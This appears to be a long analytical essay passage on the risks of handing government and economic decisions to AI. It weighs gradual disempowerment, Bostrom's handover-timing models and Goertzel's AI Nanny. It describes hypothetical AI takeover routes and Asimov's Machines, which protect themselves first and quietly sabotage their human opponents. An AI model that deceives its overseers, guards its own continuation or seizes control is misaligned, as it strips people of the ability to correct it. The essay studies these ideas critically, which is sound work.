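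Parliament was supposed to keep setting the goals, but "shorten waiting times" is too vague for the system to act on. It must be told whether a patient who gives up and pays for private treatment counts as a success, and how many weeks of waiting are worth one repaired school. It needs 4,000 such weights. Ministers discuss 20 of them and accept the system's suggestions for the rest, which include political choices that no elected person has made.

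Nobody in this example did anything obviously foolish, and patients did wait less. Several things could have stopped the process. A law could have required officials to approve every large transfer, or the ministry could have paid a team to write a rival budget each year. A public failure might have turned voters against the system. But competition works against all of these. If a neighbouring country automates its budget and can then borrow more cheaply, taxpayers will ask why they are paying a team to write a second budget that nobody uses.

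El Louadi and Ben Romdhane think the danger lies in people gradually giving up critical thinking, rather than in the technology itself. They cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study which found that people who wrote with tools such as ChatGPT had less activity in brain regions linked to memory and creativity. The study is weak evidence about ministries, where the budget officials lose their skill simply because they no longer write budgets.

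### Erosion

The ministry could still take back control of its decisions if it was willing to pay for more staff and accept some worse budgets. Erosion would make this harder because it removes institutions' reasons to listen to people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people steer them, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI took over most of the work, the dependence would disappear, and people would also be less able to steer institutions because they would have less money and bargaining power.

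Most people live by selling their labour. If AI does the same work for less, wages fall and more of the income goes to the owners of the machines. The owners may be people at first, but they face the same pressure as everyone else to leave decisions to AI. Consumers also lose influence if companies run by AI mostly sell to each other.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of income fell from 100 per cent to 10, they would be twice as rich as before but would have little say over what the economy did. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*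 (2025) describes a version of this in which people lose their jobs to AI and cannot afford to survive.

Ideas, stories and customs have always needed human minds to spread, so ideas that killed their followers tended to die out with them. AI can now produce culture, pass it on and respond to it, so ideas might spread because they exploit human weaknesses or suit AI systems, regardless of their effect on people. This argument about culture is the least convincing part of the case. Human culture produced plenty of destructive ideas without AI, and nobody has a good way to measure whether a culture is getting better or worse at serving people.

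One argument is that AI could make governments less dependent on people. Governments now need people's taxes, labour and obedience, which gives even people without a vote some power. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet leadership tried to seize power, but members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with automated police and soldiers would not face that refusal. If it also got its revenue from taxes on AI companies, it could withstand a general strike. Elections might continue, but the government could ignore the results at much less risk.

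Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely. Money buys political influence and pays for the media. A government that depends on AI companies for its revenue will hesitate to regulate them. In erosion, people first stop carrying out decisions, because machines replace workers. They then lose the power to override decisions, as strikes and refusals become less effective. People might still officially set the goals long after losing the means to enforce them.

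As 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out, this could happen even if developers prevented AI from seeking power. Each system might do exactly what its owner asked. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* traces the idea to *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which humanity goes "out with a whimper". His version, however, depends on misaligned AI. Because the erosion has no single cause, fixing one AI system would not stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* therefore recommends managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met. That could mean giving everyone a share of the income from AI.

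Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios slide towards catastrophe without fighting back. The scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the process down, whereas in reality people form movements, change laws and reject technologies. Jedlička even expects that the anticipation of superhuman AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before any such AI exists.

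This is a good reason not to treat erosion as inevitable. But resistance works best while institutions still need the people who resist. Lorry drivers can bring a country to a halt by striking, but only while lorries need drivers. If the early stages are comfortable, as they were for the patients in the budget example, people may not want to resist until they have lost much of their power to do so.

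### What an intelligence explosion would change

Only seizure depends on one system getting far ahead of everyone else, which would most likely happen through an intelligence explosion or a discontinuity. If rival systems improve at about the same pace, they can check each other. A seizure could still happen without an explosion if several systems worked together, or if people had already given one system enough access.

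Delegation can begin with software much less able than a person, such as a formula that sets interest rates. Erosion of human control requires AI that does most work, including physical work, more cheaply than people do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can reach that point through steady improvement, without a sudden jump in ability.

Preventing an intelligence explosion would therefore make a seizure much less likely. People could still lose control by the other two routes, but they would have more time to study each system. If the finance ministry's system changed completely every month, its officials would never learn one version's weaknesses before the next arrived.

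### What research on existential risk tends to leave out

Much of the academic literature does not explain how a clever machine would become a powerful one. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 papers, and removed duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject. At least two reviewers read each remaining paper.

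Almost none of the 81 papers discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, money, regulation and who owns the infrastructure. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Many gave events dates or probabilities that nobody knows how to calculate. Thorstad's paper on the singularity hypothesis was one of the few exceptions. Another, by Leggett, compared AI beyond human control to an economic system that already manipulates people in pursuit of a return on capital.

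Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are too speculative for policymakers to prioritise. Their evidence shows only that many arguments for catastrophe are incomplete, especially those that infer human defeat directly from superhuman intellect. The predictions could still be right even if the arguments for them are poor.

The search also missed important work, including *Gradual Disempowerment*, which came out four months later and is largely about the economic and political conditions that the review found missing. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases do not cover every scientific view, and they left out books and blogs, where much of this debate takes place. Search terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI" probably also favoured the more dramatic papers.

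They also criticize many of the papers for defining dangerous AI as conscious or sentient without explaining how a machine would become so. This criticism does not affect the three routes, because a machine could run a budget, replace a workforce or resist being switched off without any inner experience.

### The case for slow change and lasting human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe more fully the conditions that the review found missing. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and people deciding to adopt them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a laboratory breakthrough does not immediately change how a hospital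 works.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives examples of slow adoption. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Surveys from the following months suggested the same pattern. According to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*, 80 per cent of firms in a large survey reported that AI had no effect on their productivity or employment. In a Gallup poll from the end of 2025, 38 per cent of employees said their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as three months earlier.

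These figures are already old, and averages hide large differences. In a July talk to AI researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that software engineering and AI research were among the first fields that had to adapt. Anthropic already leaves most of its coding to Claude. People at AI companies decide how the next systems will behave, so slow adoption in hospitals and ministries gives little protection if those companies delegate quickly.

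Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the word "intelligence" confuses capability with power, which is the ability to change one's environment. They expect people and organisations to keep that power, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Many limits on an AI system are external, such as laws, permissions and physical access, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, doctors have to worry about malpractice claims, professional codes and medical device regulation, however good a chatbot's diagnoses become.

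They also doubt that AI's decisions will always be much better than people's. They think trained teams with simple tools already forecast elections almost as accurately as the available data allow. If that is true of many decisions, people have less reason to delegate them to AI. But a ministry might still delegate its forecasts to a machine that was no more accurate than its staff if the machine cost a hundredth as much.

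External limits work well against seizure, as long as the system cannot break through them. They work less well against delegation, because people remove the limits themselves. Suppose an employee who supervises an AI costs £60,000 a year and catches mistakes that would cost the company £200,000, so the company saves money by keeping the job. If a better AI makes only a tenth as many mistakes, the supervisor prevents £20,000 of losses but still costs £60,000. The company then saves money by abolishing the job, unless the law requires a supervisor.

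Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether rules that keep people in charge will survive competition. Both describe gradual change, so evidence of slow adoption cannot settle the question. If laws and professional standards keep people in charge even when they add to costs, controlling AI could become a common job. If competition wears the rules down, such jobs will disappear. Any erosion of the rules makes this loss more likely, because it weakens the people who would defend them.

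A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that AI may spread slowly but argues that people cannot control superintelligent systems without technical progress on alignment. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* disagrees and argues that controlling AI without aligning it does not look particularly hard. Nobody has yet been able to test either claim on an AI that is far more capable than people in general.

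The view of AI as "normal technology" also allows for more delegation than the name may suggest. A participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress towards AI that could run a whole company without human input. If that company competed with others run the same way, its shareholders might be unable to control it even though they owned it.

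Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position on self-improvement. In September 2025, they wrote in the guide that their reasoning held even if AI learned to improve itself, because better design would not remove the obstacles outside the system. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity, perhaps from recursive self-improvement, made AI's future effects unlike its past ones.

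He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he repeated his forecast of decades. An August 2026 essay in the pair's list, *At a glance*, uses two case studies to argue that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research on AI.

The new qualification concerns sudden change, which matters most for a seizure of control. The finance ministry adopted a useful technology gradually, over several years, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and ended up with a budget that its minister could not rewrite.

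## The case that superhuman AI would remove risks people create

A supporter of machine government could think that shorter waiting times justify the finance ministry's loss of control. They could make the same argument for areas where human mistakes do far more harm, such as war or the control of dangerous technology.

In its strongest form, this case requires a superintelligence to govern better than people would, but not perfectly. Technology keeps giving people more destructive power, while their judgement and institutions improve slowly. The chance of a catastrophe in any one year may be small, but the cumulative chance grows for as long as people stay in charge.

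### Four dangers of self-direction

Some dangers come from error and ignorance. When American scientists tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954, they expected a yield of 6 megatons because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

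Conflicts of interest can be dangerous even when nobody miscalculates. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to limit the other's power, and their arms race peaked in 1986 at about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

In a failure to cooperate, people want the same outcome, but each gains by leaving the effort to others. Most countries would benefit if every country cut its greenhouse gas emissions, but any one country saves money if it keeps polluting while the rest cut theirs.

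People can also be slow to correct a mistake they know about. Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, and within a few years doctors were warning that it would poison the public. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Real cases often mix these dangers. The arms race was also a failure to cooperate, because both countries would have been safer with fewer weapons.

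### What intellect could cure

Greater intelligence would help most in preventing errors. A system that understood nuclear physics better than the Castle Bravo team might have noticed the problem with the lithium before the test. It would still miss mistakes that only an experiment could reveal.

Intelligence would prevent some wars but not others. If two countries go to war because each expects to win, at least one of them is wrong, and a reliable forecast could persuade them to settle. But if whichever country strikes first will survive and the other will not, each has a reason to attack first, even if both understand the situation perfectly. Bostrom calls this "safe first strike". To prevent such a war, someone has to be able to stop both countries, or what the countries want has to change. Bostrom notes that the danger would be much smaller if they felt about each other as Finland and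 Sweden do.

Cooperation can also fail among people who understand the problem. Bostrom imagines a technology that saves each user a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world uses it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt that many people. If greater altruism raised that threshold to 2 per cent, it would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between the two thresholds. A clever inventor could do more by finding a harmless alternative that was cheaper, as clean energy sometimes is. Without such an alternative, somebody has to enforce a ban.

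Better science might have exposed the harm from lead sooner, but doctors' warnings did not stop companies from profiting by selling it. Governments had to overrule them. Similarly, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet Bostrom points out that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

An AI that only gave advice could therefore remove many errors while people kept all five control functions. It could also help with the other dangers, for example by designing a treaty that is easier to verify. But to remove a danger that people understand and still have reasons to create, the AI would need power over them or a way to change their aims. The case for handing over control depends on these dangers.

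### From Asimov's Machines to the singleton

"The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), describes a world in which AI has that power. In 2052 four Machines run the world economy, and famine, unemployment and war have ended. The Machines obey a law against harming humanity or letting it come to harm.

Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small faults. Steelmakers have produced 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. No human can check the Machines, because they were developed over ten rounds of design, with each artificial brain helping to calculate a more complicated one. Byerley suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring instructions, and he plans to outlaw it.

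The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines would thwart his plan. She thinks they predicted the disobedience and caused the faults themselves so that their opponents would lose important jobs. The Machines protect themselves first because their destruction would harm humanity.

When Byerley objects that people have lost their say in their own future, Calvin replies that they never had any, because economic forces, the climate and the fortunes of war had always determined that future. If she is right, people lose nothing by handing over control. But she exaggerates. People had some control and used it to make themselves safer. Nobody planned the bank runs of the early 1930s, yet the United States responded by insuring bank deposits, and runs became much rarer.

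Asimov also assumes the hardest part of the problem is already solved, because the law gives his Machines good aims. Even so, Calvin says the Machines might decide that people would be better off in a farming society or a rigid caste system, and lead them there without telling them. The Machines would then be choosing society's goals as well as the means.

The Machines come close to being a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as an agency that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that people everywhere enforce on each other. A singleton could leave room for many groups with different aims. People might hardly notice a machine singleton, because it could limit itself to a few tasks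 such as keeping the peace.

Any singleton can solve global coordination problems. Two countries can stop an arms race without trusting each other if an agency above them can forbid it. The agency can do this because of its position, not its intellect, so a world republic run by ordinary people could do it too. The argument therefore favours AI only if AI could run a singleton better than people could, or if people could never agree to form one.

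### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2019 paper gives a reason why the world may need such an agency. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided drawing a black ball more through luck than through careful policy.

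Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some of the world's billions of people would have used one, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed all the glass and metal.

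His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes;
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
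- people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as 15 per cent of humanity dying, or world output halving for more than a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not argue that it is true.

Changing people's motives would not help much against easily made weapons. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use them might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a sufficiently powerful weapon needs only one user. He thinks general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

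As an illustration, he describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI screens the recordings and passes suspicious ones to human officers. He calculates that at about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its income. He acknowledges that the system could help despots and suppress unpopular ways of life, and he does not judge whether the world should build it.

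Bostrom does not propose to put AI in charge either. In his example people still make the final decisions, so the vulnerable world hypothesis is at most part of an argument for machine rule. Anyone making that argument would also have to show that human governments are too slow or too divided to do the job. Bostrom gives some support for this by noting that governments can take decades to negotiate a treaty, while a blogger could publish instructions for a weapon within hours of reading the research behind it.

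### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed letting a machine do this job for a limited time. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a system about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would protect people from their technology while they worked out how to create a good singularity. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny* (Goertzel, 2012), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, develops the idea and also considers a version that would prevent the singularity for ever.

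The 2011 argument has five premises:

1. People cannot practically halt the advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, people need less skill and money to do great damage.
3. People become less and less able to monitor the danger.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that would predictably bring about a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

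Goertzel compares the AI Nanny to government. He dislikes being governed but thinks armed gangs would rule if governments disappeared. He thinks small Stone Age groups with simple tools did not need a government, and that people likewise have not needed an AI Nanny until now.

He would program the Nanny to work towards ending disease and scarcity, to avoid changing its own goals or quickly increasing its intelligence, and to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. He doesn't expect power to corrupt the Nanny, because he regards corruption by power as a fact about human psychology and sees no reason for an AI designed to pursue certain goals to become greedy. He admits that nobody could specify the goals perfectly, so the Nanny would have to consider thoughtful people's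 suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, although it might misunderstand that instruction too.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel's design avoids one of those problems, since a system that hardly changes itself does not have to preserve its goals through repeated redesign. But it would control the world's surveillance and robots from the start, so an error in its original goals could be disastrous. Muehlhauser and Salamon seem to have the stronger argument.

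The time limit also adds risk, because it requires a second transfer of power. If the handovers to the Nanny and later to its successor each had a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the combined risk would be almost 10 per cent.

### Standing risk and transition risk

A family living on the slope of an active volcano faces a standing risk, which accumulates the longer they stay. If the only way out is a dangerous mountain pass, crossing it is a transition risk, which they face once. Bostrom introduced this distinction in *Superintelligence* as "state risk" and "step risk", and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the term "transition risk" to Ord's book *The Precipice*.

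On this view, human self-direction carries a risk for as long as it continues, and handing control to AI carries a risk during the transition. The following example uses illustrative numbers, not estimates, to show how the two risks trade off.

Suppose that while people govern themselves, civilisation has a 0.2 per cent chance of ending in any given year. A successful handover to AI cuts this to 0.02 per cent, but the handover itself may end civilisation at once, with probability x. Over the next 100 years:

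1. Without a handover, the chance of survival is 0.998^100 = 0.819, or about 82 per cent.
2. After a successful handover, it is 0.9998^100 = 0.980.
3. Allowing for the danger of the handover, it is (1 − x) × 0.980.
4. The handover improves the odds if (1 − x) × 0.980 is greater than 0.819, which means that x must be below about 16.5 per cent.

Over 1,000 years, the chance of survival is 13.5 per cent without a handover and 81.9 per cent after a successful one, so the limit on x rises to 1 − 0.135/0.819, or about 83.5 per cent. Someone who cares about the distant future could therefore accept a handover that would probably kill everyone, if the only alternative were to leave people in charge for ever.

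But people could also wait. Suppose the transition risk is 10 per cent today. Handing over now gives a 0.9 × 0.980 = 88.2 per cent chance of surviving the century. If people wait ten years, they spend those years at the higher standing risk and the other 90 at the lower one. With a transition risk of y at that point, their chance of survival is

0.998^10 × (1 − y) × 0.9998^90 = 0.963 × (1 − y)

This exceeds 88.2 per cent if y is below about 8.4 per cent. So waiting is better if ten years of safety research can lower the transition risk by just over 1.5 percentage points.

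The 8.4 per cent limit is the same over 1,000 years, because waiting still means ten extra years at the higher standing risk. A long horizon strengthens the case for a handover eventually, but not for one soon.

If research lowered the transition risk by a tenth every year, the best plan in this example would be to wait 17 years, until the risk had fallen to about 1.7 per cent. The chance of surviving the century would then be 93.5 per cent. Waiting 50 years would bring that chance back below 90 per cent, because the standing risk would keep accumulating after research had removed most of the transition risk.

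### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom has since published a much larger model of the same choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The paper compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation that might kill them, though the disease will kill them without it.

He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he calculates, they could expect about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore increases life expectancy if

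(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If people gained only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure gives little support to the claim that AI would protect people from the risks of governing themselves, because nearly all of the gain comes from curing disease and ageing. In Bostrom's model, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that catastrophes people cause make up 0.2 percentage points of this, and that AI reduces them to 0.02 but does nothing about disease or ageing. Life expectancy then rises from 40 years to about 43, and the acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to about 7 per cent.

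An average can also obscure who bears the losses. The formula gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would surely reject that plan.

Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety improves. The best delay is short if safety research progresses very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Intermediate to slow progress justifies the longest waits. In most of his cases the best delay is a few years at most, because people keep dying of other causes. For example, if a 10 per cent transition risk falls by a tenth a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by one percentage point while about 2.5 per cent of people die. Launching at once would then be best under his basic model, whereas waiting 17 years was best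 for civilisation's survival in the earlier example.

The best timing for superhuman AI depends heavily on whether the goal is to save as many living people as possible or to keep civilisation going. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and says that including future generations would need a separate analysis. Even among the living, he notes, the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy.

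In his more detailed model, the best strategy is to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before full use, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers can study the real system, fairly fast for perhaps another year, and more slowly after that. The launch could also come earlier if the system kept passing tests, or later if it kept failing them. But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that systems just short of full capability might make the world more dangerous in the meantime, for example by helping people build bioweapons.

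In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper does recommend speed in many of its scenarios, but its preferred pause would require developers to hold back a finished system that could make them enormously rich, while their rivals were catching up.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

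One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Civilisation has never ended and nobody has handed the world to a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate either risk. In an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational, but it calls any estimate of the best level of risk very speculative.

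The usual reply is that people have to choose anyway. If they refuse to hand over control because the risks are unknown, they are still betting that self-direction is safer. Doing the calculation at least makes them state their assumptions. How much this helps depends on how sensitive the answer is to those assumptions. The next table repeats the example for three levels of standing risk. The last column assumes that the transition risk starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

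| Standing risk per year, before and after | Highest acceptable transition risk over 100 years | Best time to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02%, then 0.002% | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 0.2%, then 0.02% | 16.5% | 17 years |
| 1%, then 0.1% | 59.5% | 2 years |

The acceptable risk ranges from under 2 per cent to almost 60 across these three rows, none of which is absurd, so a government cannot use the calculation to decide whether to accept a 10 per cent risk today. The calculation is more useful on timing, because some delay is better than none in all three rows. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder with a similar rule, in which the best moment comes when safety is improving only as fast as the background risk is accumulating. People may find it easier to judge whether safety research is still making progress than to estimate the chance of extinction.

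The calculation also assumes that one decision-maker weighs the risk for everybody. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even bigger risks. They might then respond to better safety techniques by launching earlier, which could cancel some of the gain in safety.

### What the case needs

For a handover to bring the standing risk down and keep it down, five things have to be true:

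1. The AI is competent. It has to predict the effects of wars, laws and new technologies better than people can, which is a different skill from proving theorems.
2. It has good goals. Greater intellect may not bring these with it, and a competent system with bad goals would be more dangerous than an incompetent one.
3. It has sufficient reach. To prevent a war, it must be able to restrain governments, and to prevent a homemade plague, it must be able to find the laboratory.
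4. It has no dangerous rivals. Two superintelligences serving hostile countries could repeat the nuclear arms race at a much faster pace.
5. It stays stable. Its goals and its position have to last for as long as the calculation assumes, through repairs, upgrades and attacks.

If each of the five premises had a 90 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only 59 per cent. They are probably not independent. For example, a very competent system would be better at keeping rivals away. Not every failure would be a catastrophe, either. If an AI were incompetent but people could still switch it off, they might suffer no more than a few bad years.

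The third premise rules out some milder versions of machine rule, such as AI that runs only companies, because it could not stop governments from going to war. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* argues that companies run by superintelligent machines would make life better, because they would have to obey the law and sell people things they want. It considers superintelligent governments far more dangerous, since governments make their own laws and compete through force.

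An AI's reach, stability and lack of rivals all make mistakes about its goals harder to correct. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton might last forever if it could use surveillance and other security technology to prevent any challenge from within. He also wrote that when a single country adopts ruinous policies today, competitors overtake it, some of its people emigrate, other states may intervene, and more successful societies give reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures unless it had deliberately preserved a variety of societies inside its borders.

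## How handing over decisions moves risk

The survival calculation adds up the danger before and after a handover to AI, but it leaves out who makes the dangerous decisions and who suffers when they go wrong. Sociologists who study risk usually start with those questions. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann distinguished "risk" from "danger". A possible loss is a risk for people who would trace it to their own decision, and a danger for people who would trace it to something outside their control, including other people's decisions.

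In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) explain the distinction between risk and danger with a sixteenth-century ship. Capture by pirates was a risk for a sailor who chose to cross the Atlantic, but a danger for a slave on the same ship, who had no choice. Likewise, politicians who decide to run nuclear power stations take a risk that is a danger for families across the border.

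Paaßen and colleagues apply the distinction to AI, arguing that people who use an AI system to make decisions take a risk, while the people those decisions affect face a danger. They describe a health insurer that uses AI to predict illness and charges some customers more as a result. The insurer can drop the system if it works badly, but its customers cannot. The customers have reason to distrust the system even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer profits when it predicts too much illness.

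If a whole society handed over all its decisions, its risks would become dangers. People would face war and economic policy much as they now face earthquakes, as events they don't decide. The generation that chose the handover would take one last risk, and later generations would inherit the result as a danger.

This change does not in itself make anyone less safe. Someone who switches from driving to the train swaps a risk for a danger, and becomes much less likely to die in a crash. Most people already face war as a danger. In October 1962 a few dozen officials in Washington and Moscow decided whether the Cuban missile crisis would become a nuclear war, and about three billion other people had no say. But those officials and their families lived within range of the missiles. An AI would not share the danger in this way, so only its goals would restrain it.

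The distinction also affects what people will put up with. Kaufmann and Wichum (2016) explain in *Risk and Security* that Luhmann thought people's willingness to accept a threatening future depends heavily on whether they see it as a result of their own decisions. Iguchi's *Risk Sociology and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* draws on the same theory, in which decision-makers see a possible loss as something they might cause themselves, people shut out of the decision see it as the result of others' mistakes, and the two groups come into conflict. An AI government could therefore cause fewer deaths than a human one and still meet more resistance.

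### When protection creates new hazards

In *World at Risk* (2008), Ulrich Beck, another German sociologist, calls hazards that come from attempts to solve other problems "manufactured uncertainties". These hazards spread across borders and generations, nobody can calculate them properly, and money may not make up for the damage. The people who profit can often shift the danger to poorer countries or to people not yet born.

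Refrigerators are a good example. Early models used poisonous gases such as methyl chloride, and leaks killed people in their homes. Around 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley helped introduce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were much less poisonous and did not burn. This made kitchens safer, but CFCs drifted into the upper atmosphere and thinned the ozone layer, which raised the risk of skin cancer even for people who had never owned a refrigerator.

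In 1987 governments agreed to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The agreement was possible because scientists could measure the damage and identify its cause, and because governments still had the power to ban the chemicals.

An AI that protected people from themselves would be a protective technology too. Kaufmann and Wichum report Luhmann's related point that adding safety systems makes a large technology more complex, which can make it harder to control. Still, Beck describes a tendency rather than a law. Whether a handover would follow that tendency depends on how particular risks would move.

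### The choice of goals

An AI could understand the world almost perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a superintelligence whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

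Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill is useful for any goal, so having more of it gives a system no reason to adopt a better goal. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Some people think that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and then do it. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the similar hope that, under good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. In that case, even a global dictatorship could turn out well. A superintelligence that reasoned better than any philosopher might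 seem even more likely to reach the truth.

But the AI would have to act on moral truth as well as discover it. A con artist may understand exactly what a victim values and use that knowledge to rob them. Some philosophers reply that anyone who fully understood morality would necessarily act on it. Bostrom answers that a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability that understanding requires.

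He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares normally about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still plan his weeks brilliantly.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that most people are unlikely to converge on the good, even with superintelligent advice. It argues that much of today's moral agreement is instrumental. For example, one person may want peace because killing is wrong and another because war is bad for business, and they would disagree if a war became profitable. Past moral progress may also have depended on circumstances that could easily have been different.

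In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. That doesn't mean engineers would build one. Developers choose what to train for, and today's models learn from human writing, which may give them something close to human values. The thesis defeats the argument that AI will be good because it is clever, but it doesn't show how likely AI is to be bad.

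It does mean that someone has to get the goals right, and greater skill can make a mistake in them more expensive. Suppose a region has £100 million to divide between flood defences and clinics, and the benefit of each grows with the square root of the money spent on it. An even split produces √50 + √50, or 14.1 units of benefit. Now suppose that whoever writes the region's goals forgets about clinics:

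- A clumsy administration moves only half of the clinics' money to flood defences. The total benefit is √75 + √25, or 13.7.
- An efficient AI moves all of it. The total benefit is √100, or 10.

The same omission causes a loss of 3 per cent in the first case and 29 per cent in the second. Human governments also leave things out of their goals, but patients complain and officials sometimes bend the rules. An AI that ran everything from one written goal might not allow either.

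### Whoever gives the instructions

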